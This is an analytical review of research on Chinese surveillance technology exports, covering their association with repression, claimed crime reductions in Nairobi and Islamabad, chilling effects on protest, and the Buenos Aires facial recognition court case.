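Price may explain part of the tilt, because Chinese equipment is cheap and the main comparison controls for the total size of the buyer's economy but not for income per person. The researchers tested 167 other characteristics of importing countries one at a time, and the political system had one of the largest associations with buying from China. But testing characteristics separately can't show how much of the tilt would remain after accounting for income per person. Chinese aid doesn't seem to explain the tilt, since controlling for it barely changed the result.

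The list also has no measure of scale. The researchers know the price of only about 5% of the deals, so a pilot with a few cameras counts as much as a national network.

### Imports and unrest

Beraja and colleagues also tested whether governments buy surveillance AI when they face unrest. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports, and compared each country's calmer years with its more troubled ones. In autocracies and weak democracies, when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the data), the chance of a surveillance AI deal with China in the same year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. The chance was not significantly higher in the years just before or after. They found no such pattern for China's other advanced goods or among mature democracies.

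The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The 7-point estimate, from the simplest version of the test, falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the 10-point estimate only just meets it.

The timing is also puzzling, because governments rarely buy a camera network within months of deciding they want one. In Uganda, Parliament approved the loan two years after the murder that prompted the president's order. Unrest might push a government to sign a deal it has been negotiating for years, as the Westgate attack did in Kenya. Or it might affect only the publicity a deal gets. The researchers identified the deals from company announcements and news stories, and Cameroon put its Huawei contract on a front page during a political crisis.

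News coverage could produce a similar pattern, because more unrest and more deals would be recorded in years when foreign reporters pay attention to a country. If so, deals with American suppliers should also rise with unrest, and the researchers found that they did not. But the average autocracy or weak democracy made fewer than one such deal in the whole period, so a rise would have been hard to detect.

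The biggest difficulty in applying the finding to counterterrorism is how the researchers define unrest. They count twelve kinds of event, including protests, official investigations, threats, assaults, fighting and mass violence, so a bombing raises the measure just as a march does. A government that bought cameras in response to a wave of attacks, as it said it did, would fit the finding as well as one that bought them to suppress protests. Separating protests from attacks would be a fairly simple way to test which kind of event precedes purchases.

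The researchers also compared the quality of elections at the start and end of the period. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality fell further where governments had imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. The researchers suggest that the imports and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten its control, and they don't claim that the imports caused the decline. They also found that imports of Chinese weapons rose with unrest in a similar way.

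They also report that one of the 21 countries with above-median Chinese imports during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 with lower imports. This difference could easily be due to chance. If imports had no effect, the high-import group would include at most one of the six new democracies about 11% of the time.

### What happened after Huawei arrived

Carter and Carter used AidData's record of 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They examined whether online repression grew more after a project began than it would have otherwise, and by how much.

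Nobody can observe what a country would have done without Huawei, so the researchers estimate it with a method called generalised synthetic control. Suppose a country receives its first large project in 2010. The researchers use countries that received no such projects to identify trends that countries share. They then find the mixture of those trends that best matches the recipient's record before 2010 and project it forward. The estimated effect is the difference between the country's actual record after 2010 and the projection, averaged over all recipients. The researchers require at least five years of data before the project and adjust for protests, coups, elections, income and access to electricity.

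As a check, the researchers hid some of the years before each project and tried to predict them. The predictions were close enough to the real figures to support the method. The method is less reliable when something else changes at the same time as the purchase. If a president decides in 2010 to crack down on critics and buys Huawei equipment as part of the plan, the method counts the whole crackdown as an effect of the purchase.

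The measures of repression come from V-Dem, an academic project that asks experts to rate each country every year. On its scale for internet filtering, where higher numbers mean more repression, the average autocracy scores 0.94 and the average democracy −1.28. The table shows the estimated effects of projects worth at least $1 million. Its last column gives results from an alternative method, difference-in-differences, reported in the online appendix (Carter and Carter 2024).

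| Form of online repression | Autocracies, main method | Democracies, main method | Autocracies, alternative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | +0.40 | +0.08 | +0.26 |
| Internet shutdowns | +0.43 | −0.13 | +0.28 |
| Social-media monitoring | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| Arrests for political posts | +0.21 | −0.18 | +0.13 |

In autocracies, all four effects are statistically significant under the main method. The first three are roughly a fifth to a quarter of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and the effect on arrests is about a tenth of that gap. In democracies, none of the effects in the table is significant at the usual level.

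The results for filtering and shutdowns are the most convincing, because effects appear in autocracies under both methods and differ clearly from those in democracies under the main method. Monitoring is the measure closest to surveillance, but it has the weakest evidence. Its effect almost disappears under the alternative method, although the article describes the results as broadly similar. Under the main method, the estimate for democracies is half that for autocracies, but the estimates are too uncertain to show a difference.

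The experts' ratings may also be wrong, because an expert who sees a lot of Chinese activity in a country might assume that its government spies more. To check for this, the researchers tested whether Chinese aid, weapons and official finance had the same apparent effect as Huawei projects. They report no evidence of such an effect, but in their appendix, Chinese official finance was followed by significantly higher ratings for monitoring and arrests in autocracies, and by higher ratings for monitoring in democracies. The experts may have made that assumption, but official finance also pays for many Huawei projects, so the test may have partly measured Huawei's apparent effect again.

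The finding held up better in a second check, in which Carter and Carter replaced V-Dem's ratings with those of Freedom House, an American organisation that scores internet freedom. Scores still fell in autocracies after Huawei projects, by about three points on a 100-point scale. Freedom House's ratings also come from analysts, but it makes them separately from V-Dem's.

The main results are about the internet, and Huawei's projects are mostly telephone and data networks. None of the four measures concerns street cameras or facial recognition. The projects also had no measurable effect on the number of protests, in autocracies or democracies.

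### Why the studies disagree about who buys

Beraja and colleagues find that Chinese surveillance AI goes disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. Carter and Carter do not find this pattern in Huawei's projects. They find that a country was more likely to receive one if it had a large population, low income per person and an existing aid relationship with China.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from studies counting different goods. Communications make up about 90% of the value of the Huawei projects. The largest item is a $300 million credit to Indonesia's state telephone company, and poor democracies need phone lines as much as poor autocracies do. Excluding Indonesia, nearly 70% of the money went to autocracies, but the difference between autocracies and democracies disappears after controlling for income, population and other factors. Carter and Carter note that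 facial recognition follows a different pattern.

The studies also define democracy differently. Beraja and colleagues group weak democracies with autocracies, while Carter and Carter classify every country as either a democracy or an autocracy and set a fairly low bar for democracy. An elected government with weak courts can therefore be grouped with autocracies in the first study and counted as a democracy in the second.

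A third count, CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), identified 73 Huawei agreements for safe city systems in 52 countries. Freedom House rated the countries "partly free" in 44% of the agreements and "not free" in 27%. Worldwide, about 30% of countries were partly free and 25% not free at the time. Huawei's safe city business was thus much more concentrated in partly free countries than in not free ones. CSIS also found that income predicted a purchase about as well as freedom did, with 71% of the agreements in middle-income countries.

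### Supplier or buyer

Restricting Chinese exports should help if Chinese technology makes governments more repressive, but if a government's own institutions determine how it uses the technology, a ban would mostly send repressive governments to other sellers.

The statistics give more support to the second view. Carter and Carter find that internet shutdowns increased after Huawei projects in autocracies but not in democracies. Among democracies, they find that Huawei projects were associated with more repression where courts, the press and civil society were weak. By their estimates, the effect on social-media monitoring falls to zero at about 0.8 on V-Dem's rule-of-law index, which runs from 0 to 1. This part of the analysis uses the alternative method, and they present it as a suggestion for further work.

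Beraja and colleagues found no reliable decline in the quality of elections in mature democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Among autocracies and weak democracies, imports from the United States were associated with about as large a decline as imports from China, though the estimate for US imports is less certain.

Huawei makes the same argument about Kenya as it did about Ecuador. In *Huawei's surveillance tech in Kenya* (Francois, 2020), the company's public affairs director for southern Africa says the Kenyan police are responsible for operating the system in line with national law. Huawei has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument could still be correct.

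One good reply is that institutions can weaken after a purchase, so a system that was safe under one government may not be safe under the next. Zambia is Carter and Carter's main example of an elected government that used Huawei technology against its critics. Another is that vendors also supply cheap credit and sometimes engineers, which helps most where the police couldn't run the system alone.

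China may also sell a product better suited to political control. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese police bought facial recognition partly to suppress unrest, and that the companies that won these contracts gained data, improved their products and became more likely to export. According to IEEE Spectrum's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, the same team's earlier work concluded that this benefit to both the state and the companies undermines the idea that autocracy and innovation don't go together.

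Neither team directly compared similar buyers of Chinese and rival systems, which weakens the case against the supplier. Carter and Carter found that growth in internet access, broadband and telephone lines had no effect on repression, and conclude that Huawei is distinctive. But the spread of broadband is very different from a contract with Ericsson or Nokia to build a government network. A direct comparison should include sales like one described in Feldstein's *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (2022), an $18.5 million system for monitoring internet traffic that Pakistan bought from the Canadian company Sandvine.

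Feldstein expects the outcome in weak democracies to depend on how the world market and domestic conditions interact, which fits the evidence better than an explanation based on either alone. A government's own institutions seem to influence how it uses the equipment more than the supplier does. Chinese suppliers matter mainly because they make the equipment easy to get, especially for governments that Western companies serve less. Export controls could therefore slow a government with weak courts, but they are unlikely to change what it wants.

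### Did crime and terrorism fall?

Governments buy these systems on the promise of safety, so the record on crime ought to be easier to check than the record on repression. The best-known claim of a reduction in crime comes from a Huawei press release for a safe city conference in Africa. Huawei said that crime in the areas of Kenya its system covered had fallen by 46% between 2014 and 2015, citing the Kenyan police's annual report.

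CSIS checked the claimed 46% fall in crime in 2015 against police statistics, which showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the other city with the system. Crime could still have fallen sharply in the parts of each city that the cameras covered, but Huawei published no figures for those areas. *Impact of CCTV on Police Operations Outcomes in Nairobi City County, Kenya* (Kirui, Muiya and colleagues, 2024), a Kenyatta University study, reports that Nairobi's cameras have operated since mid-2015. If so, half of that year had passed before the system was running.

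The strongest evidence for the cameras is that reported crime fell in Nairobi in 2015 while it rose by 4% nationally. Kenyan police credited the cameras, according to Nairobi News' *Nairobi streets safer as crime rate drops*. The improvement did not last. Francois reports 6,732 crimes in Nairobi in 2014 and 7,434 in 2017, an increase of 10%. The city's population was growing by more than 3% a year, so crime per resident was about the same as before the cameras. An essay by Phionah Uhuru for the Edgelands Institute reports 6,686 crimes in 2021, almost the same as in 2014 despite a considerably larger population. Pandemic restrictions were in force for much of 2021, so it is hard to credit the cameras with the lower rate per resident.

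Islamabad's experience is similar. Its command centre, with 1,950 cameras, cost about $100 million and opened in 2016. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Huawei's Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype* (2019) reports that robberies, burglaries and thefts fell 6.7% in 2016 but by 2018 were 24% above their 2015 level. A legislative committee found that half the cameras were out of order. Some crimes fell again in early 2019.

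Huawei told Bloomberg Businessweek that comparing crime figures before and after installation can be misleading, because its technology makes police much better at analysing crime. The objection is reasonable, since a force that answers more calls will probably record more crimes, but Huawei's own 46% claim relied on the same comparison.

Huawei has made other claims that outsiders can't check. Its case study *Safaricom* says the average police response time in Kenya fell from 30 minutes to 8. A presentation that CSIS examined credits an unnamed city's system with raising "citizen satisfaction" from 60.2% to 98.3%. EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* concludes that a lack of data makes the benefits of Nairobi's system hard to establish. In 2024, nine years after the cameras started working, Kirui and colleagues still described the system's impact as unclear.

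A better test would compare streets that received cameras with similar streets that did not, before and after installation. Such studies in cities in the Americas have found anything from a fall in crime of about a fifth near the cameras to no benefit. The police in Nairobi, Kampala and Islamabad know when and where they installed each camera, so they could allow the same comparison. *Effect of Police Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Urban Crime and Violence*, a research design for Kampala, covers 740 police cameras by district and notes the need for such evaluations.

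Terrorism is harder to study this way because attacks are so rare that a fall from one year to the next may be chance. The evidence consists mainly of individual incidents. When al-Shabaab attacked a Nairobi hotel in January 2019, officers used the command centre to direct responders and trace the attackers' vehicle, according to police and Huawei staff who spoke to Francois. Their account is plausible, since such a system should be good at these tasks, but both groups had reasons to praise the system, and the cameras had not prevented the attack. This fits the 11-country study, which found no clear evidence that cameras reduced terrorism or serious crime.

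### How surveillance reduces protest in China

Country-level data can't show how a camera or an algorithm would stop a protest, but China has enough cities, cameras and protests for researchers to study this within one country. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, an August 2026 conference paper, separates two ways this could happen. People may avoid protesting where they can see a camera, or police may use software to identify organisers and intervene before a protest grows.

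The researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 locations. They matched the results with 136,330 protests and with records of which cities had bought facial recognition. Protests were less common within 200 metres of the places with the most cameras, but there were signs that some had moved 200 to 400 metres away. Camera density had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest.

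This association may not be causal, because cities that buy facial recognition may also have more police or better-funded local governments. Reverse causation is less of a concern, because Chinese local governments tend to spend more on surveillance after periods with many protests, which would make facial recognition look less effective than it is.

Other work on China suggests that surveillance technology also depends on a large workforce. In *Under Watchful Eyes*, Guo (2024) studied the neighbourhood workers who visit residents, record who moves in and settle complaints. In many neighbourhoods, these workers start each month with ten points and can lose up to five for letting a complaint turn into collective action. Guo found that more workers made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, but more cameras did not.

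Local governments watch these workers too. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, analysed 51,611 government procurement contracts and found that protests fell in cities that monitored their neighbourhood workers digitally, for example by tracking their phones and requiring live photographs from patrols. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes this monitoring as a solution to rulers' old problem of not knowing whether their agents were doing the work.

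Few importing countries have such a workforce. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that autocracies buying Chinese hardware will improve their surveillance but won't gain China's capabilities, which depend on the Communist Party's organisation. This may help explain why Carter and Carter found no effect of Huawei projects on protest. It also suggests that a city with ordinary cameras gains more political control by adding facial recognition and a good photo database than by adding more cameras. Kenya's planned system would add both.

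### The missing variable

Neither dataset records the declared purpose of a purchase. Beraja and colleagues recorded the exporter, the importer, the year, the company and whether a deal involved smart city technology. Carter and Carter have each project's sector and value but don't know what most contracts contain, so they use the price as a rough guide to how sophisticated the equipment is. Neither study can therefore show whether governments that cite terrorism are more likely to misuse what they buy than governments that cite traffic management.

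Researchers could fill much of this gap from existing documents, because loan records often state a purpose, as those for Guinea and the Philippines do. They could then compare each purchase with the number of terrorist attacks in the preceding years. If many governments that cited counterterrorism had faced few attacks, that would be evidence of pretext across the market. Mission creep would be harder to measure, because researchers would also need to know how police used each system several years later, which governments rarely publish.

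## What interviews, surveys and experiments show

The chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, contacts or protest because they expect the government to be watching. A looter who stays at home for fear of cameras is not an example, because looting is unlawful. A government can therefore discourage protest without arresting anyone. People need not fear prison to be affected. In *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) point out that some just want to avoid the state's attention.

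It is hard to prove that surveillance deters people, because the evidence is what they did not do, such as attend a march. American courts have dismissed such claims as "subjective" or "too speculative", according to *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, 2023).

Researchers have several ways around this problem. They can interview people about what they stopped doing and why, which yields detail but relies on people's own accounts. In a survey experiment, researchers tell randomly chosen participants about surveillance and compare their answers with those of the other participants. A clear difference is probably due to the information, but the answers are only about what people say they think or would do. A natural experiment compares people before and after a real event that suddenly changed surveillance, or what people knew about it. The best-known case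 is Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American mass surveillance, after which people seem to have searched less for information that might look suspicious. However, other things may have changed at the same time.

### What activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe gave up

Murray and colleagues interviewed 44 opposition members, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists, 32 in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. The researchers chose people who had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it.

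Many interviewees had become more careful about what they said. One Ugandan had toned down their television appearances at the request of station owners, who also feared surveillance, and now spoke "in parables". A Zimbabwean artist had turned down well-paid work that might have caused trouble with the authorities. Some people still got information out through others. Another Zimbabwean, whose public profile gave some protection, said about a third of their tweets came from people who were afraid to post the information themselves.

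Interviewees also lost contacts. One Ugandan said that even embassies kept their distance because they thought meeting activists under surveillance would put them at risk.

The most politically important change is in how people organise. A Zimbabwean activist described giving up big demonstrations for small ones among trusted friends, because a larger group might include someone who would expose the organisers. A protest movement can shrink this way even if nobody has changed their mind about the government.

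The researchers did not count how many people reported each change. They chose people who believed they were under surveillance, which probably makes the effect look stronger than it is among the general public. But all the interviewees were still politically active, so the sample missed anyone who had left politics out of fear, which biases it in the opposite direction.

These interviews are also weak evidence about cameras. Interviewees mostly described informers, phones and social media, and Murray and colleagues chose not to separate the effects of different methods. The interviews cannot separate fear of surveillance from fear of violence either. Several Zimbabweans talked about torture and enforced disappearance, which would frighten activists even if the state had no surveillance technology. But a milder version of the effect appears where the police are less violent. Murray and colleagues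 cite British research in which landowners who had let anti-fracking protesters camp on their land withdrew their support after the police contacted them.

### Eighteen people in Nigeria

For *Victims Speak*, published in May 2026, Spaces for Change gathered accounts at two sessions of its SpyStop Laboratory, in August and December 2025. The sessions offered legal help, phone checks and counselling to people who had experienced illegal surveillance or were vulnerable to it. According to Anthony-Uko (2026), in *Stakeholders Decry Surveillance Tech Diversion From Tackling Insecurity To Silencing Civil Actors*, the report covers 18 people, including seven journalists. The others included lawyers, bloggers, campaigners and community organisers.

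Participants described officers tracking them through their SIM cards, seizing their devices and following them in person. AsheNews reports that many suffered severe distress, censored themselves and withdrew from public debate. The most detailed published case is in Afonne's *2027 elections*. After a journalist published a report critical of public officials, he faced 17 cyberattacks in one day and received threatening calls from people who knew his movements. He went into hiding for a time and communicated only through trusted intermediaries. Hiding goes beyond self-censorship because it also makes a reporter difficult for sources to reach.

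Victoria Ibezim-Ohaeri, who directs Spaces for Change, says many of the cases went to court and judges dismissed them. She takes this as a sign that the surveillance was often meant to intimidate. Poor police work could also explain the dismissals, but a failed prosecution can frighten its target either way.

At a separate Spaces for Change meeting, a protester spoke about his arrest by the National Intelligence Agency. Ukaegbu's *Privacy at risk* reports that the arrest frightened him less than learning that agents had access to his messages and call records, and that he now distrusts every call.

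Ibezim-Ohaeri also says that many Nigerians are afraid to support candidates openly ahead of the 2027 elections. She may be right, but 18 people who attended sessions for surveillance victims can't show how voters in general feel. That would take a survey of randomly chosen voters.

### Telling students that someone is watching

The most informative experiment is in Xu's *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*. In March 2019, Xu gave a paper survey to 539 students in dining halls and on campus roads at two universities in northern and western China. The students read about a university that had moved residents from a new dormitory to a worse one without a refund. The residents were considering an online petition to the education ministry. The students also read a reminder that the university could punish those who took part.

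Xu then randomly assigned the students to read one of three versions, in which the university used student informers, monitored students digitally, or did not know who was taking part. The main analysis covers 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading their version, and the table shows changes relative to the third group.

| Outcome | Average | Informers | Digital surveillance |
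|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow residents (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | No significant change |
| Willingness to join the petition (1–4) | 2.3 | No significant change | −0.28 |
| Expected share of other residents joining | 43.7% | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |

Xu concludes that digital surveillance deters people about as well as informers do but causes less resentment and mistrust. This might help explain how governments have expanded it so quickly.

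The last row may matter most. Xu's analysis suggests that students became less willing to join mainly because they expected fewer others to join, not because they trusted each other less. Someone who isn't afraid may still stay home if they expect everyone else to.

The size of these effects depends on the scenarios. The informer version described betrayal and informers' rewards, so part of the drop in trust came from those details. The comparison group read that the university didn't know who was taking part, which is more reassurance than real protesters usually get. The petition was online, where digital monitoring is an obvious threat. Digital surveillance had almost no effect on students' willingness to complain to each other in person.

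Xu also used a natural experiment. On 12 August 2015, explosions at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and censorship on the social network Weibo rose about tenfold. A national survey of 10,968 people was under way at the time, so Xu could compare internet users interviewed shortly before and shortly after the explosions. The later group was less confident that the law protected public criticism of the government and more likely to expect officials to obstruct petitions. Trust in other people did not differ between the groups.

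It is hard to know how much of this was due to surveillance. People who see posts disappear learn that someone is reading them, but also that the government is hiding something about a disaster. Xu found larger effects in provinces that had built more surveillance infrastructure, which supports the surveillance explanation. But the survey asked about people's confidence, not whether they had stopped posting or petitioning.

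Some evidence comes from outside China. In November 2023, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Before asking sensitive questions, Karpa randomly gave some respondents a reminder of government surveillance, some an assurance of privacy and some neither. In a summary titled *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa concludes that surveillance chills political speech by signalling that the state can repress. The effect was on better-informed people, a group that usually includes activists and journalists.

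### How long the effect lasts

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, used two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national social surveys to study whether people get used to surveillance. They found that new surveillance significantly increased people's everyday compliance with the authorities, but the effect faded, and strengthening the surveillance later did not sustain it. They attribute this to people becoming used to the monitoring and revising their estimate of the risk of breaking rules.

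Zhu's *Privacy cynicism and diminishing utility of state surveillance* also describes surveillance becoming less useful to the state. Zhu studied more than 600,000 posts and 24 million comments on Weibo after the platform began showing users' locations. Weibo introduced the location labels for posts about the war in Ukraine, then extended them to every post and comment, a small case of mission creep.

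Both studies are about everyday behaviour, so they may not apply to protest, where the penalties are much heavier. But if fear of protesting fades in the same way, a government that relies on it has to keep renewing it. The arrests that followed protests in Uganda and Nigeria may have renewed that fear, whether or not the police intended it.

### People who welcome cameras

Many people like street cameras. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025), 2,133 Chinese internet users, mostly young, rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). All of them first read that surveillance helps catch criminals and control epidemics. Some then read that the state uses it to monitor everyone, suppress dissent, or both. One example was officials using Covid-19 health codes to stop people withdrawing money from their bank accounts.

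| Type of surveillance | Average support | Fall after reading about both aims |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | 5.4% |
| Tracking phone locations | 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing phone use | 2.2 | 12.6% |

These falls come from a calculation that adjusts for age, political trust and other factors but leaves out more than a fifth of the respondents. A simple comparison of the randomly assigned groups gives somewhat smaller falls of about 3% to 10%. Respondents may have hidden some of their opposition, although the results held up when Chen and Zhan adjusted for signs of self-censorship.

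People who had read about both aims still supported street cameras, at about 3.3 out of 4. The researchers call their subject resistance, but they measured opinions, and someone can disapprove of a system while complying with it. Learning that police use cameras against protesters could make a person less supportive of cameras and also less likely to protest.

Governments therefore face a trade-off, because surveillance deters people only if they know about it, and knowing about it lowers their support. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, note that authoritarian states largely conceal their more intrusive methods. Cameroon gave up some of that secrecy with its front-page announcement of its Huawei contract, possibly to deter people.

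Cameras also make some people feel safer. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* (2025) combines Chinese procurement records from 2013 to 2017 with a national household survey. Where camera spending per person was 10% higher, locals rated their safety 0.2 units higher, but migrants felt safer only if they had social ties, especially with neighbours.

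Nigerian critics of surveillance also accept the case for it. Ibezim-Ohaeri says her organisation wants the state to use surveillance on armed groups.

Public approval of surveillance and a chilling effect can exist in the same city because they mostly occur among different people. Murray and colleagues argue that the effect is strongest among people who oppose the existing order. These opponents are a small part of most national samples, so a survey could find that 80% of residents like the cameras while the people who would organise a march are too afraid to do so.

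### Whether belief in a working system is enough

The Chinese findings may not apply in countries that lack China's large surveillance workforce or where cameras often fail, as they did in Nigeria and Islamabad.

The belief that one is being watched has some effect by itself. Students in Xu's study reacted to a hypothetical surveillance system described in a questionnaire. One Ugandan told Murray and colleagues that activists could not organise by phone because people thought the network was infiltrated, and that belief would disrupt their work even if nobody was listening.

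Warnings from rights groups may add to the fear. GhanaWeb (2025) quotes an Unwanted Witness report on several African countries that says WhatsApp and Signal "are compromised", probably by malware. Malware could compromise the apps on an infected phone, but readers might conclude that the apps are unsafe for everyone and switch to ordinary calls and texts, which are easier to intercept.

Belief in the cameras has not prevented large protests, however. Crowds gathered in the areas with the most cameras in Kampala in 2020 and in Nairobi in 2024 and 2025. More people might have come without the cameras, but the deterrent effect was clearly limited. If Chen and Zhan are right that people revise their estimate of the risk, this effect should fade faster where cameras are broken, because people will notice that nothing happens to those who ignore them.

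Police in poorer countries can maintain this fear by other means. Stevens and colleagues argue that cheap labour in the global south has revived human surveillance, which agencies combine with online monitoring, for example by infiltrating encrypted chat groups. Xu's finding that digital surveillance does little damage to trust therefore probably doesn't apply to Zimbabwe, where activists face both. The mistrust those activists described is much closer to what Xu found in the informer scenario.

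Broken cameras usually look the same as working ones from the street, so researchers could use them to test how much the belief that cameras work deters protest. With a police force's maintenance records, they could compare how often people protest near each kind. If protesters avoided both equally, the police would not need a working system to deter them.

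## What courts, legislatures and regulators in buying countries have stopped

A safeguard has worked if it changed what the police or an intelligence agency did, by ending a use of surveillance, getting a purchase cancelled or narrowed, getting data deleted, or winning redress for a victim. Passing a law does not count, because laws can widen surveillance as well as limit it. Section 36A gave Kenya's agencies a new power to intercept calls, and two Serbian bills would have given the police a legal basis for scanning faces in the street. *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of the 11-country study, reports Jili's warning that governments often use legislation to make surveillance legitimate.

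Zambia cancelled its safe city contract in 2013 but revived the project in 2016, so the cancellation delayed it without stopping it.

### Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria

None of the 11 governments in the study assessed the risks to human rights before installing its cameras, according to CMS. A purchase is easiest to narrow before the government has borrowed the money or signed for the equipment. In April 2019, Uganda's Parliament approved the loan without waiting for the camera law that its own committee had recommended. MPs could have withheld the money until the law existed, but after approving the loan they had little left to bargain with.

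Kenya's National Assembly also had the power to stop the Safaricom contract in 2014, but its security committee mainly asked about price and competence.

Courts usually get involved after an arrest. In Kenya, a court ruling freed David Mokaya, the student whose phone records police got without court orders. But an acquittal deters only detectives who want a conviction, not officers who use phone records to find someone and hold him in secret, because no magistrate ever reviews their evidence.

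In Nigeria, agencies have disobeyed the courts. The State Security Service ignored an order to charge or release the men it had taken from a vehicle, and the finance ministry took three years to answer an order about the Abuja cameras. The security service says that since its leadership changed in 2024, it has compensated some people it wrongly held. If so, the redress resulted from a change of director, and the next director could stop paying.

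The facts in these three countries came from a police spokesman's briefing, a phone company's witness and journalists' interviews, rather than from an inspector who had read the search logs in a command centre. Secrecy also hindered people whose job was to check the purchases, such as Uganda's loan committee and Nigeria's procurement chief.

### Buenos Aires: comparing the searches with the list

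The best-documented success concerns a system that Buenos Aires bought to catch fugitives. In April 2019 the city began comparing faces on some of its cameras with photographs of people wanted by the courts. The names came from CONARC, a national register of arrest warrants, and the photographs from the national identity registry.

City law allowed the system to search only for people on the register or named in a court order, and forbade operators to load anyone else's face. It also required a committee of city legislators to monitor the system and the security ministry to report results to the ombudsman. The fullest account of how these checks worked in practice is an April 2022 injunction, *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino O.D.I.A. sobre otros procesos incidentales* (2022), from a city court, the Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 2.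 The judge, Roberto Gallardo, found that the legislators had never formed their committee, that the ombudsman lacked the information to do his job, and that the ministry had apparently not audited itself. Nobody had assessed the system's impact on personal data.

In 2019 police held Guillermo Ibarrola for almost a week because a fugitive had the same name (Brodersen, 2025, *Reconocimiento facial*). In court, the human rights organisation CELS cited city figures showing 1,648 people brought before the courts and 141 false positives, or about one wrongful stop for every 12 people correctly found. The city blamed errors in the national register and said there had been no false positives since it adjusted the system in September 2019. But corrections were slow, and the ombudsman recorded that police stopped a man by mistake in May 2019 and his identity number still carried the warrant in November.

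The pandemic stopped the system before any judge did. The city switched it off in April 2020 because people were wearing masks.

Later that year the Argentine Observatory of Information Rights, known as ODIA, sued the city, and CELS joined the case. The city argued that the claimants had not shown the system affected them in particular. If courts had accepted this argument, it would have ended most lawsuits over surveillance, because people rarely know that police have searched for them. In August 2021 the appeals court let the case go ahead, ruling that ODIA was defending society's interest in privacy and equal treatment.

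Gallardo then ordered an inspection of the police monitoring centre. He asked the national justice ministry for a list of everyone on the register of warrants, and the identity registry for a list of everyone whose biometric data it had sent to the city's security ministry. No judge or regulator is known to have done the same with the African systems. The warrant register listed about 35,000 people in April 2019 and about 40,000 when the justice ministry replied. Between April 2019 and March 2022 the city made about 9.9 million requests for biometric data. According to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023), these requests covered 7.5 million people, more than twice the population of the city.

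The judge also printed the dates on which the city had requested data on some well-known people, including President Alberto Fernández, the journalists Viviana Canosa and Eduardo Feinmann, and Estela de Carlotto, who leads the Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo, a human rights group. The city requested data on the vice-president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, more than 200 times, sometimes in the middle of the night. It requested data on Eduardo Belliboni, who leads a movement of unemployed workers, 14 times, including five times in one week of September 2019.

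These logs are less conclusive than they look. Most of the requests date from the period when face recognition was switched off. In La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento*, the city's security minister, Marcelo D'Alessandro, says the requests had nothing to do with that system. The city's agreement with the registry also covered crime prevention and investigation, so ordinary identity checks could account for many of the requests. Not everyone named was an opponent of the city government. Patricia Bullrich, who appears 18 times, then led the party that governed the city. Curious officers or an automatic process could explain some of the pattern. The five requests about Belliboni in one week are more suspicious, and comparing such clusters with the dates of protests would show whether police looked people up because of demonstrations.

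The decisive evidence came from an expert who examined the face-recognition system and found 15,459 people in it who were not on the register, according to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026). The law forbade this, and identity checks cannot explain it. Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* adds that someone had deleted hundreds of records, so the true number may be higher.

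In July 2022, before Gallardo could give the final judgment, the city's highest court removed him from the case at the city's request and upheld the city's appeal against his injunction, La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reports. In an earlier attempt to remove him, the city had argued that he was gathering evidence neither side had asked for, and so acting as a party to the case. This is a fair worry about any judge, but without that evidence the court would have had to rely on the city's own account of how it used the system. CELS notes that the removal came just when the expert's report had made a decision possible.

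The evidence remained in the case after the judge was replaced. His successor, Elena Liberatori, ruled in September 2022 that the city had put the system into operation unconstitutionally, and the appeals court agreed on 28 April 2023. It barred the city from restarting the system until the oversight bodies were working, investigators had established whether the software treated some groups differently, and the city had informed the public about the system and reported on its operation. In February 2024 a court was due to hold a hearing on the conditions for a restart, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’s facial recognition system to be examined by court*. The system was still suspended when Amnesty International published its report in August 2026.

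The second condition may be the hardest to meet. In *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2023), the judgment of the Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC, the city explains that it had licensed the software and had no access to the source code. Testers could still measure error rates without the code, as the National Physical Laboratory did in Britain, but they would need the vendor's cooperation or a working copy of the software.

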